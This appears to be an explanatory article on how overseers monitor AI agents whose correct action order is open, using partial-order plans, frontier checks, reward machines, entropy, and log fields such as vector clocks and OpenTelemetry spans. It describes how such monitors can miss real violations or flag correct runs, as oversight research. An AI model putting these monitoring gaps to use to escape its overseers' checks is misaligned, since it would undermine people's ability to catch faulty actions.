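# Monitoring learned agents whose intended action order is not fixed

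## Plans that leave the order of actions open

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing one action after another. Some agents learn to do this by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Others are language models that call tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a cloud provider's control interface. An overseer, either a person or a second program, watches the actions and tries to catch the ones that go wrong. A great many tasks have several correct orders, so an overseer that raises an alarm at the first departure from one expected sequence can flag correct behavior. Researchers in automated planning have studied such tasks since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary for monitoring them comes from that field.

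An action is a single step that changes the state of the world, and a goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. In the simplest notation, a state *s* is the set of facts that are true. Each action *a* has preconditions PRE(*a*), the facts that must hold before the agent can take it. Its effects are ADD(*a*), the facts it makes true, and DEL(*a*), the facts it makes false. The agent can take *a* when PRE(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state afterwards is (*s* \ DEL(*a*)) ∪ ADD(*a*).

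A partial-order plan is a set of actions with only the ordering constraints that the goal requires, each of which places one action before another. A linearization is a complete sequence of the plan's actions that respects all of the constraints. Muise, McIlraith and Beck, in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, call a partial-order plan valid when every linearization can run from the starting state and reaches the goal. As long as the world behaves as expected, this strict standard lets the agent settle the open part of the order at the last moment, in any way the constraints allow, and still succeed.

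Planning programs produce these plans using a strategy called least commitment. The planner orders two actions only when one supplies or could undo something the other needs. Otherwise it leaves them as an unordered pair, and the plan allows either order.

### A cloud set-up task with five actions

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, recorded language model agents working on six cloud set-up tasks. The smallest takes five actions and ends with one running server.

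| Action | What it does | Must come after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | creates a private network | nothing |
| W | creates a subnet, a section of that network | V |
| S | creates a security group, a named set of firewall rules | V |
| A | authorises the group, by adding a rule that lets traffic in | S |
| R | runs the server | W and A |

V must come first, R must come last, and S must come before A. W can go before S, between S and A, or after A. The plan therefore has three linearizations, VWSAR, VSWAR and VSAWR, out of 5! = 120 possible orders of the five actions. An overseer who accepted only the script VWSAR would reject two of the three correct orders, while one who checked only that all five actions had happened would accept 117 wrong ones. Both orders of each unordered pair (W with S, and W with A) occurred in practice across the ten successful runs that Li and colleagues recorded for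 this task.

Planners often record the reason for an ordering constraint as a causal link, which consists of two actions and a fact that the earlier action makes true and the later one needs. V creates a network and W needs one, so the causal link from V to W includes the fact that a network exists.

Causal links matter most when the plan contains an action that could break one. Suppose that company rules require the agent to wipe the default firewall rules from every new security group, and call this action X. X has to follow S. But X wipes all the rules in the group, including the one that A adds, and the link from A to R carries the fact that the group is authorised. If X fell between A and R, that fact would be false when R ran. Planners call X a threat to the link. The planner can remove the threat by putting X before A or after R. If the goal also requires that traffic can reach the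 server at the end, putting X last would block that traffic. So the planner adds the constraint "X before A", which nothing in the inputs or outputs of the two actions would have suggested.

The five-action task has a constraint of this less visible kind too. The inputs that Li and colleagues list for R include a subnet identifier and a security group identifier, which W and S supply, but nothing that A produces. The requirement that A precede R comes from a graph that cloud architects drew by hand. A plan derived from inputs and outputs alone would omit that constraint and allow five linearizations instead of three. In the two extra ones, the server starts before its security group is authorised. The usefulness of a partial-order plan for oversight therefore depends on whether the people who wrote it included such constraints.

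### The frontier and the completed set

To follow a run, the overseer needs two sets. The completed set contains the actions done so far, whatever order they were done in. The frontier contains the actions not yet done whose required predecessors are all done. Here is the run VSWAR:

| Action taken | Completed set afterwards | Frontier afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | empty | V |
| V | V | W, S |
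| S | V, S | W, A |
| W | V, S, W | A |
| A | V, S, W, A | R |
| R | all five | empty |

A sequence of the plan's actions is permitted if and only if each action was in the frontier when the agent took it. If the agent had tried R right after W, the overseer would have seen the error immediately, because only A was in the frontier then.

The overseer can also discard the order in which the agent completed the actions and keep only the completed set. After V, S and W, the frontier is the same whether the agent did W before S or S before W. Whether the state of the world is also the same depends on whether the two actions commute, meaning that neither disables the other and both orders lead to the same state. The cloud plan has eight possible completed sets: the empty set, {V}, {V, W}, {V, S}, {V, W, S}, {V, S, A}, {V, W, S, A} and the full set.

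In this small task the sets outnumber the orders, eight to three, but the orders quickly overtake the sets as plans get looser. With *k* actions and no constraints, there are *k*! orders but only 2^*k* completed sets. For *k* = 10 that is 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 sets. Constraints reduce both numbers, but the gap can stay wide. Two independent chains of ten actions each, with a fixed order inside each chain, can interleave in 184,756 ways, but the completed set depends only on how far each chain has got, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 possibilities. The overseer of a single run doesn't have to visit every possible set, because a run of *k* actions passes through only *k* + 1 of them, counting the empty one.

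### Why nobody counts the orders of a large plan

Counting by hand worked for five actions, but counting the linearizations of a partial order is #P-complete in general, as Li and colleagues note. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions exist when any proposed solution is easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. No known algorithm counts linearizations in time polynomial in the number of actions, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. In *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved a 1991 conjecture that counting remains #P-complete even for partial orders of height two, in which no chain of constraints links more than two actions.

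A standard exact method counts the possible orders by working through the sets of completed actions. The number of ways to reach a set is the sum of the ways to reach the sets that are one action smaller. In the cloud task, there is one way to reach {V, W} and one way to reach {V, S}, so there are two ways to reach {V, W, S}. There is one way to reach {V, S, A}, so {V, W, S, A} has 2 + 1 = 3, and adding R leaves the count at three. For *n* actions, the work grows in the worst case like *n* · 2^*n*. This is far less than listing *n*! orders, but still impractical for a loose plan with fifty actions. Random sampling can give approximate counts for larger plans.

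The overseer can monitor a run despite this hardness, because checking it requires no count, only an update to the frontier after each action. A count is needed to calculate how probable a run is if all permitted orders are equally likely. In the cloud task, that assumption makes S twice as probable as W after V, because two of the three linearizations continue with S. An agent that picked evenly from the frontier would choose S and W equally often. Li and colleagues timed a statistical method that relies on the equal-likelihood assumption, using a scientific workflow of 22 tasks. Each iteration required 704 counts and took 42 seconds, and they projected more than 1,100 hours for 100,000 iterations. Their own method avoids counting by scoring each choice against the frontier.

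### What a single partial order cannot express

All the linearizations of a partial-order plan contain the same actions. A plan of this kind can therefore leave *when* open but not *whether*. Suppose the cloud provider also offers a template, T, that creates a subnet and an authorised security group in one step. The agent could then finish with V, T, R instead of the original five actions. No single partial order covers both routes, since each of its linearizations would have to include T along with W, S and A. The overseer needs a set of plans, one for each choice of means, and has to keep every plan in play that the run has not yet ruled out. (Maximally permissive reward machines, a device for training agents, start from such a set.)

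Even when the actions are fixed, a single partial order cannot express some rules about order. If the goal requires only a running server, X, the action that wipes the firewall rules, may come before A or after R, but not between them. Leaving X unordered with both A and R would also allow it between them, so covering both permitted positions takes two plans. Repeated actions are also a problem. Li and colleagues treat an action that occurs twice as two separate actions, which works once a run is over and the repeats can be counted. A plan written beforehand cannot express "retry until it succeeds" without a limit on the number of tries.

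### Policies, traces and three sources of varying order

A trained agent usually comes with a policy rather than the explicit plan assumed so far. A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. In a reinforcement learning agent, this may be a neural network that maps observations to actions. In a language model agent, it is the model itself, which takes the conversation and tool results so far as input and produces the next call. A policy need not contain a list of ordering constraints, so the overseer has to get them from somewhere else or do without them.

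Running the policy produces a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, with their arguments and results where these were logged. If the order of actions differs between two traces of the same task, the difference has three possible sources, which call for different responses.

One reason runs can differ in the order of W and S is that the plan doesn't fix it. Both orders are equally correct, so the overseer can't tell from the order whether the agent is working properly.

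The logger can also impose an order on actions. Two actions may run at the same time, but a log that is a plain list must still put one before the other. When Li and colleagues turned the records of scientific workflows into sequences, they sorted tasks by start time and broke ties alphabetically by task identifier, so the order of tied tasks in the trace depends only on their identifiers.

The remaining source is the policy. One language model may always initialise a database before it configures the network while another always does the reverse, as Li and colleagues warn, and an observer who watched only one of them could mistake its habit for a requirement. The same model can also vary from run to run, because language models normally sample their output at random. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required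 searching several documents. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. Those models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences per ten runs. All the models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more or less consistent.

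Neither set of figures measures variation in order alone, because two runs also count as distinct when one calls a different tool or calls the same tool one more time. *GraphACM* (2026), a later proposal for measuring consistency, criticizes exact-match measures for treating two sequences as different even if they differ by a single inserted action. It instead compares the agent's choices at equivalent states.

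Softer measures of similarity have the same problem when the order of actions is open. Yagubyan scores a pair of runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tool sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from one. Any two of the three cloud linearizations are two edits apart, so they score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, well below the study's average of 0.87, even though neither run contains a mistake. Low scores did go with failure on Yagubyan's tasks (61% correct for the less consistent half, 90% for the more consistent half), which he attributes to wrong or missing tools. On a task whose order is open, the same score would make correct runs look suspect.

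### The overseer's three questions

With a partial-order plan, an overseer can check whether the run so far is permitted, which is more precise than asking whether two runs look alike. The overseer checks each action against the frontier, and the answer is conclusive if the plan is right and the log records the order correctly. If there are several plans, the run is permitted when at least one of them allows it.

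The frontier also shows which actions may come next, but not which one the agent will choose. After V, for example, the plan allows W and S. That choice depends on the agent's policy, so predicting it requires evidence about the agent as well as the task.

Before the agent acts, the overseer can check whether a safety rule holds in every permitted order. The rule "no server runs before its security group is authorised" holds in all three linearizations of the cloud plan. The rule "no subnet exists alongside a group that still lacks its authorisation" fails in two of them, VWSAR and VSWAR, because both pass through the completed set {V, W, S}. Only VSAWR avoids that set. An agent could therefore break the second rule while following the plan, and an overseer who checked only the ordering constraints would miss the violation.

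## How training settles the order a policy follows

A policy can carry out a task in a steady order without storing that order anywhere. Suppose that an agent for the cloud task follows five rules and always applies the first one that fits:

1. If there is no network, create one.
2. If there is no subnet, create one.
3. If there is no security group, create one.
4. If the group lacks its authorisation, authorise it.
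5. Otherwise, run the server.

Starting from an empty account, these rules produce the order V, W, S, A, R. If a colleague has already created the network and the group (V and S), they produce W, A, R. If rules 2 and 3 are swapped, the agent does V, S, W, A, R from an empty account. The order depends on both the rules and the starting state, and it appears only when the policy runs. The task requires V before W but doesn't require W before S, and the list of rules doesn't show this difference.

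A neural network policy has numerical weights instead of rules like this agent's. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The network may form something like a plan, and researchers look for signs of one in its activations, but training doesn't require one.

### Rewards that fix an order

The simplest reward for such a task is −1 for every step until the goal is met. The agent then maximizes its total reward by finishing in as few steps as possible, and two orders that take the same number of steps give the same total.

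Other rewards depend on the order itself. *RLAF* (2025) describes one that gives +5 for each subgoal completed in the correct order, −1 for an attempt out of order, and +10 at the end. If a designer used this reward for the cloud task and specified VWSAR as the correct order, the agent would learn to put W before S simply because the designer had listed them that way.

An ordinary reward depends only on the current step, so it can't make the reward for a subnet depend on something else having come first, unless the state records it. A reward machine adds memory of earlier steps. It is a finite automaton with a set of states *U*, a starting state *u*₀, a transition function δ_u and a reward function δ_r. After each action, a labelling function translates the new state of the environment into high-level facts or events, such as "has wood". The machine then moves from *u* to *u*′ = δ_u(*u*,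 event) and outputs the reward δ_r(*u*, *u*′). During training the policy receives the machine's state along with its observation, so it can act differently in the same place at different stages of the task. The transitions may allow several orders or only one, as in the patrol task of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), where the agent must visit rooms A, B, C and D in turn.

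### One plan or all of them

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) examines how much an agent loses when its reward machine allows too few action orders. The experiments use CraftWorld, a grid world based on Minecraft. In one task the agent has to build a bridge. An iron bridge takes wood and iron, which the agent processes in a factory. A rope bridge takes wood and grass, which it processes in a toolshed.

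A machine built from one sequential plan, such as wood, grass, toolshed, advances only when those events occur in that order, so an agent that starts next to the grass still has to fetch the wood first. A machine built from the partial-order plan for the rope bridge lets the agent collect wood and grass in either order, but gives it no credit for an iron bridge.

The maximally permissive machine covers every partial-order plan for the goal. A planner finds these plans by working backwards from the goal, trying every action that could supply a missing fact and every way of removing a threat to a causal link. For the bridge it finds two plans, which together have four linearizations. Each state of the machine is the sequence of fact sets that the agent has passed through. From the start, the machine can advance on wood, iron or grass. If wood comes first, it then accepts iron or grass. If iron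 or grass comes first, it then accepts only wood. Counting the goal, that makes nine states. The machine gives a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every state, the best policy under the permissive machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy under a machine built from one partial-order plan. They also prove that the latter earns at least as much, again from every state, as the best policy under a machine built from one sequential plan. The proof relies on each machine allowing everything the narrower one allows, so the second comparison holds only when the sequential plan is a linearization of the partial-order plan. Otherwise it can fail, as on a map with grass nearby and iron far away, where a sequential plan for the rope bridge can beat the partial-order plan for the iron bridge.

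A second theorem states when the permissive machine leads to a solution as short as an unrestricted search would find. The planner's vocabulary has to include the facts that the shortest solution passes through. For example, if the vocabulary omits grass, no machine built from the planner's plans can properly reward building a rope bridge that requires grass.

The experiments used three tasks (building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem), each on ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. On every map, Varricchione and colleagues trained one agent per machine for 10 million steps and tested it every 10,000 steps from five fixed starting positions. The agents with permissive machines earned the highest rewards on all three tasks, but they learned more slowly than the others, most clearly on the gold-or-gem task. Agents with a single partial-order plan earned the next highest rewards,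 followed by those with a single sequential plan.

The published reward curves pool all the single-plan agents of each type, including those whose plan suits the map badly. They therefore show how much reward is lost by picking a plan blindly, which is more than the difference between the permissive agent and the best single-plan agent. On one gold-or-gem map, the permissive agent and the agent trained only on the gem plan both finished in 60 steps. The agent trained on the rope-bridge plan took 63, and the one trained on the iron-bridge plan still couldn't finish after 10 million training steps.

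A reward that allows several orders doesn't make the agent vary its order, though. Each step earns a reward of −1, so the best policy takes the shortest route from any given cell and will normally follow just one of the four orders from there.

Later work has made flexible machines smaller and easier to write. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* keeps whole histories as states, so ten subtasks in free order would need more than six million states. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) labels each state with its remaining subtasks (the agenda), the current objective and the depth reached, and merges states whose labels match. Ten subtasks have only 1,024 possible sets of remaining work. *RM-VLM* (2026) prompts a language model to write the machines from a description of the task, with a separate machine for each independent subgoal. Combining these machines leaves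 the order between subgoals open. *RM-VLM* also prompts the model to add necessary preconditions that the description omits. If the model left out the requirement that A precede R in the cloud task, training would reward the two faulty orders as fully as the three correct ones.

### How far a policy can narrow an open choice

After V, the frontier of the cloud task is {W, S}. Suppose the policy chooses W with probability *p*, independently in each run. The policy then takes an average of 1/(1 − *p*) runs to choose S for the first time, which is 2 runs for *p* = 0.5, 10 for *p* = 0.9 and 100 for *p* = 0.99.

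| *p* | Mean number of W-first runs before S appears | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing S | Chance that ten runs all choose W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 29 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 299 | 90% |

The consistency studies by Mehta and Yagubyan ran each task ten times, which is enough to reveal an even split but will usually miss an alternative that the agent takes one time in a hundred.

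Training can move *p* away from 0.5 even when both orders earn the same reward. Take a policy that computes *p* from one adjustable number θ by the logistic formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). In policy gradient methods, a common family, the average update to θ is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_W − *R*_S), where *R*_W and *R*_S are the average rewards after each choice. With equal rewards, the average update is zero at every value of *p*. But individual updates are noisy, so a run of high rewards after W can raise *p*, and the average update does not bring it back down. Once *p* is near 1, the agent seldom tries S and the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny, so the preference tends to stay. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), in a more general analysis, attributes the loss of diversity over long training to accumulated variance.

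Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are. A choice between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit when one of them has probability 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that entropy often drops rapidly when developers train language models on rewards that a program can check. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes the effect on research agents that take more than 75 turns with their tools. One early choice made with little randomness can determine which sources the agent reaches, and a policy whose entropy has collapsed keeps running nearly identical searches. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that entropy can also surge repeatedly during agent training. Two versions of one agent, saved at different points in training, may therefore differ a good deal in how fixed their action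 order is.

A standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the entropy to the reward. For a single choice, the best *p* then satisfies *p*/(1 − *p*) = exp((*R*_W − *R*_S)/β), with entropy in natural units. When the rewards are equal, the best *p* is now 0.5, whereas reward alone favored no value. If choosing W first earns one more unit of reward than choosing S first, the best *p* is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.2. Some methods also count the entropy of later choices. In the cloud task, choosing S first leaves more orders possible than choosing W first, so with equal rewards the best *p* falls to one third, which makes all three linearizations equally likely.

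This simple pattern rarely holds for language models. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* defines their entropy as an average over tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and only a few tokens in a tool call determine which tool it is. The average can therefore stay high because the wording varies, even when *p* is 0.99. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also reports that ordinary entropy bonuses do little to improve task performance in language model training, but this finding doesn't settle how they affect the order of actions. Another remedy penalises the policy for moving away from an earlier version of itself, which keeps *p* near its earlier value but also preserves any habit the earlier version had.

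### What repeated runs look like

After training, the sampling temperature *T* changes *p* again. If one token decides between W and S, the odds of W become (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*T*). A policy with *p* = 0.9 at temperature 1 has *p* ≈ 0.96 at temperature 0.7, and at temperature 0 it should always choose W.

In practice temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a single order. Mehta ran 20 questions five times each at three temperatures and counted the distinct action sequences:

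| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points for any of the four. Gemini 3 Pro had repeated itself in more than 99% of runs, even at 0.7, until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. An overseer who watched it before that change might have mistaken an artefact of the configuration for a very rigid policy.

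Newer models vary as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including releases from April and May 2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model ran each task five times, at temperature 0 if it allowed that setting. In the models run at temperature 0, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors that depend on server load. The agents used similar mixes of action types from run to run, but the order of their actions was much less consistent, which the paper calls "what but not when".

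They read the gap as a weakness in planning and point out that varying sequences make compliance audits harder. But the gap may not be a weakness where the order is open, since the correct orders of the cloud task also contain the same mix of actions in different sequences. The gap also depends on run length as well as order. An agent that went through the same five actions twice would match the mix of a single pass perfectly but score only 0.5 when the sequences are compared by counting edits, purely because its run was longer.

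Order also seems to add little to predicting failure. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared each run of five models with three further runs of the same task. One score uses only the types of action that occurred, and another counts the edits between the two sequences. The score that ignores order was typically among the best consistency measures at predicting success, although the error margins were wide and no measure worked everywhere. This fits Yagubyan's view that failures come from wrong or missing tools, which a score can detect without using order.

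### Habit and requirement

An overseer who sees W before S in every trace can't tell from that alone whether the task requires this order. A policy that does W first with probability *p* = 0.99 has a 37% chance of doing so in 100 consecutive runs. In the log, this habit looks the same as V before W, which the task does require. Methods that infer ordering constraints from past runs face the same ambiguity.

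More runs help only if they cover the situations in which the preference changes, because *p* depends on what the agent observes. On one of the CraftWorld maps, the iron bridge is quicker from the upper half and the rope bridge from the lower half. With the same weights, a well-trained permissive agent would gather iron when it starts in the upper half and grass when it starts in the lower half. Someone who watched it start a thousand times in the upper half could wrongly conclude that bridges require iron.

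This problem affects Yagubyan's advice on monitoring. He found that 60% of first differences between runs arose in the first two steps, and he recommends comparing the first two tool calls with a reference sequence from earlier runs. In the cloud task, W and S compete for the second call. If the reference were VW, the check would flag every correct run that starts with VS but pass a run that went V, W, R and started a server with no security group. The number of alarms would also depend heavily on the model. Mehta found that runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions for Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

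To separate habits from requirements, the overseer needs evidence from outside the agent's usual behavior, such as the result of trying the other order in a test account. If the overseer tries to create the subnet before the network, the call fails at once, so V before W is a requirement. If it creates the security group before the subnet, the call succeeds, so W before S is a habit. Running the server before authorising its group may well succeed too, even though that order breaks a requirement. The test reveals this requirement only if it also checks whether the server ever ran without its authorisation.

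## What a log must record about order

To tell whether a server ever ran without its authorisation, an overseer has to know when the authorisation took effect and when the server started. Many logs give each action a single timestamp, which can hide the answer. Suppose that an agent's calls to the cloud provider overlap like this:

| Action | Started | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | 0 s | 2 s |
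| W | 3 s | 7 s |
| S | 4 s | 5 s |
| A | 8 s | 11 s |
| R | 10 s | 14 s |

The run's actions are in the order VWSAR when sorted by start time and VSWAR when sorted by finish time. Both are permitted linearizations, so either list passes a frontier check. But R started one second before A had finished, so the agent launched the server while its security group still lacked the authorisation. If the log records both times, the overseer can apply a stricter test, in which one action precedes another only if it finished before the other started. This test shows that W and S overlap, which the plan allows, and that A and R also overlap, which violates the plan.

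Even precise timestamps don't show which actions depended on which. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes after the agent reads it, the run fails even though every step ran in order. The log shows that the agent read the price before confirming, but it also shows every other action the agent took before confirming. To find the fault, someone has to know that the confirmation depended on that price.

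### Happens-before and logical clocks

Timestamps become less reliable when several agents run on separate machines, because a clock that is two seconds slow can swap two log entries. In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that needs no synchronised clocks. Each agent counts as a process, which does one thing at a time and exchanges messages with other processes. An event *a* happens before an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in any of these cases:

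1. The same process did *a* earlier than *b*.
2. *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
3. Some event *c* connects them, with *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent. They may be minutes apart, but no message could have carried information from one to the other.

A Lamport clock tracks this relation with one counter per process, starting at 0. Before each event, the process adds 1 to its counter and stamps the event with the result. Each message carries the stamp of its send event. When a process receives a message, it first raises its counter to the message's stamp if that is larger, then adds 1 as usual. If *a* → *b*, then *a* has the smaller stamp. But a smaller stamp doesn't prove that *a* → *b*, because concurrent events can also have different stamps.

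Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern introduced independently in 1988, remove this ambiguity. Each process keeps a list with one counter for every process, and adds 1 to its own entry before each event. A message carries the sender's whole list. The receiver takes the larger value for each entry and then adds 1 to its own. Now *a* → *b* if and only if *a*'s list is no larger than *b*'s in any entry and smaller in at least one.

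Suppose a main agent, M, creates the network and then asks sub-agent P to create the subnet (W) and sub-agent Q to create the security group (S). After both report back, M authorises the group and runs the server. The vector entries below are in the order M, P, Q.

| Process | Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | V | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| M | sends P its task | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
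| M | sends Q its task | 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| P | receives its task | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| P | **W** | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| P | reports to M | 5 | (2, 3, 0) |
| Q | receives its task | 4 | (3, 0, 1) |
| Q | **S** | 5 | (3, 0, 2) |
| Q | reports to M | 6 | (3, 0, 3) |
| M | receives P's report | 6 | (4, 3, 0) |
| M | receives Q's report | 7 | (5, 3, 3) |
| M | A | 8 | (6, 3, 3) |
| M | R | 9 | (7, 3, 3) |

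Neither W nor S happened before the other, because W's vector has the larger second entry and S's has the larger first and third entries. The Lamport stamps, 4 for W and 5 for S, make W look earlier, but they would have been reversed if M had contacted Q before P. A tool that checks ordering rules on this log has to consider both orders.

The plan also leaves W and A unordered, but here W → A because M waited for both reports before continuing. Happens-before covers everything that could have influenced an action, which is usually more than what the action depended on. If a single agent makes one call at a time, every earlier event happens before every later one, so a vector clock reduces to a step counter and doesn't show which earlier events an action depended on.

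Vector clocks can also miss one action's influence on another. If P writes a file and Q later reads it, with no message between them, the clocks show the two events as concurrent. To catch this, the logging software has to treat the write as sending a message and the read as receiving it, which requires a record of the state each action reads and writes.

### Agents that spawn other agents

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a record for teams like M, P and Q. An orchestration trace is a graph of events over time. Besides tool calls, its events include spawning a sub-agent, delegating a task, communicating, returning a result, combining results and deciding to stop. In the example above, M's two task messages are delegations and the two reports are returns. A plain list of tool calls would contain only V, W, S, A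 and R, omitting the other eight events, which show that W and S were concurrent.

Zhang's proposal is meant for training. When a team succeeds or fails, the developer has to decide how much credit to give each of the main agent's choices: when to spawn a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. The proposal includes a machine-readable format so that others can store and replay traces.

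A trace in this format shows that one agent sent another a message, but not whether the message changed anything. Researchers have done little work on that question. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only two assign training signals to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reports that its K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, though Zhang treats these figures as the company's claim. A vector clock for a team of that size has 301 entries, so stamping 4,000 steps records about 1.2 million numbers, or a few megabytes. It is harder to make every message carry the clock, including messages that pass through outside tools that don't support it.

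### The fields of an auditable record

*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is part of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation is recorded as a span with a start time, an end time and usually a parent, the span that called it. The conventions add names for details specific to AI systems. The table compares the fields an overseer needs with the April 2026 conventions for tool calls.

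| Field | What the overseer learns from it | OpenTelemetry tool-call span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call identifier | which result belongs to which call | recommended if available |
| Parent step | which agent or step issued the call | part of every span that has a parent |
| Start and end times | whether two actions overlapped | part of every span |
| Arguments | which group the agent authorised | off unless the developer opts in |
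| Result | what the call produced | off unless the developer opts in |
| State read and written | influence that passed through no message | no field |
| Parallel batch | which calls the model requested together | no field |

The missing dependencies can't be recovered from each span's parent. If one agent performs all five cloud actions, that agent's span can be the parent of all five. R also depends on both W and A, but a span has only one parent. Under the wider standard, developers can link a span to any number of others, including R to both W and A, but the tool-call conventions don't require or recommend this.

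The log must record the batch because a language model can request several calls in a single response. If it requests W and S together, it chose S before seeing W's result. The surrounding software may still finish W before starting S. Someone who saw only the times could then wrongly conclude that the agent had waited for the subnet before deciding to create the group.

Arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive data. OpenTelemetry also advises against capturing the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since they are often large as well as sensitive. Developers can opt in, or store the content separately and put references to it in the log. But without the arguments, an overseer can miss a serious mistake. Suppose the agent creates two security groups, authorises the first and attaches the second to the server. An overseer who sees only the action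 names, V, S, S, W, A, R, could take this for a correct run with a spare group, and would need the arguments to see that the server's group has no authorisation.

Under the same default, the log also doesn't show which tool calls the model requested together. An overseer can work this out if the developer opts in to recording the model's output messages, because each message corresponds to one response and can contain several tool calls with their identifiers.

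For whole agents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, a conversation identifier and the sampling temperature. If an agent that always did W first starts doing S first, the overseer can use these to check whether someone installed a new version or raised the temperature.

Both sets of conventions had the status "Development" in April 2026, so their fields could still change. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later attribute list, shows that every current attribute has moved to a separate repository. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, that repository is also still in development and includes an operation for planning.

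Research on agent logs has a similar gap. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods on ten criteria. Three concern where a method records events (whole runs, single calls or communication between agents), and five concern what it records (execution context, inputs and results, metadata such as timestamps, reasoning, and permissions). None of the ten covers which step used which earlier result. The closest is execution context, which includes changing state and the relations between agents.

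The last two criteria concern how the method captures events, which affects what it can record about order. Software inside the agent's framework can record which calls came from the same response. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives only the calls, but it can catch calls that bypass the framework's logging.

### How strong the evidence for a dependency is

Even when the log has all of these fields, someone still has to work out the dependencies. Zhao represents each run as a graph with two layers of edges. Execution edges show which agent issued a step and which step came next, and a program can read them directly from the trace. Dependency edges show which earlier step or resource a step relied on. Each dependency edge has one of three grades:

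- **Observed**: the trace itself shows the access, as when a coding agent edits a named file.
- **Declared**: developers added logging for reads and writes that the ordinary trace omits.
- **Inferred**: the log doesn't show the access, and an assumption fills the gap. The weakest assumption, full history, is that each step used every earlier step.

For a single agent that makes one call at a time, full history is the same as happens-before.

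Two steps joined by an "observed" edge may have touched the same thing without the later step relying on the earlier one. Which earlier step the edge points to also depends on the rule used. For coding and web tasks, Zhao links each access to the most recent earlier access to the same resource. For tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use with databases, each step links to the most recent step that produced an identifier it uses. For the related tau-bench, each important write links to every earlier database read, because the trace doesn't show which read the write used.

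The choice of rule matters a great deal for order. Take the cloud run VSWAR, and suppose that W and S both name the network, A names the group, and R names the subnet and the group. The rules then give these edges:

| Source of the edges | Edges | Orders of the five actions that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | V→W, V→S, S→A, W→R, A→R | 3 |
| Most recent producer of an identifier | V→W, V→S, S→A, W→R, S→R | 5 |
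| Most recent access to the same resource | V→S, S→W, S→A, W→R, A→R | 2 |
| Full history | all ten pairs | 1 |

The identifier rule misses A→R, as would any plan derived from inputs and outputs alone. The resource rule finds it, since A was the last action to touch the group before R. But S was also the last action to touch the network before W, so the resource rule adds S→W, which the task doesn't require. From the run VWSAR, it would add W→S instead. An overseer who treated the edges from one run as a plan would therefore accept wrong orders under the identifier rule and reject a correct one under the resource rule. Statistical methods that recover constraints from many runs are meant to reduce these errors.

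An intervention gives stronger evidence than any of these rules. For the booking agent, someone could change the price in a test run and check whether the confirmation changes. Zhao notes that EDGE, another system from 2026, distinguishes edges validated by intervention from those supported only by observation.

#### Predicting failure from dependencies

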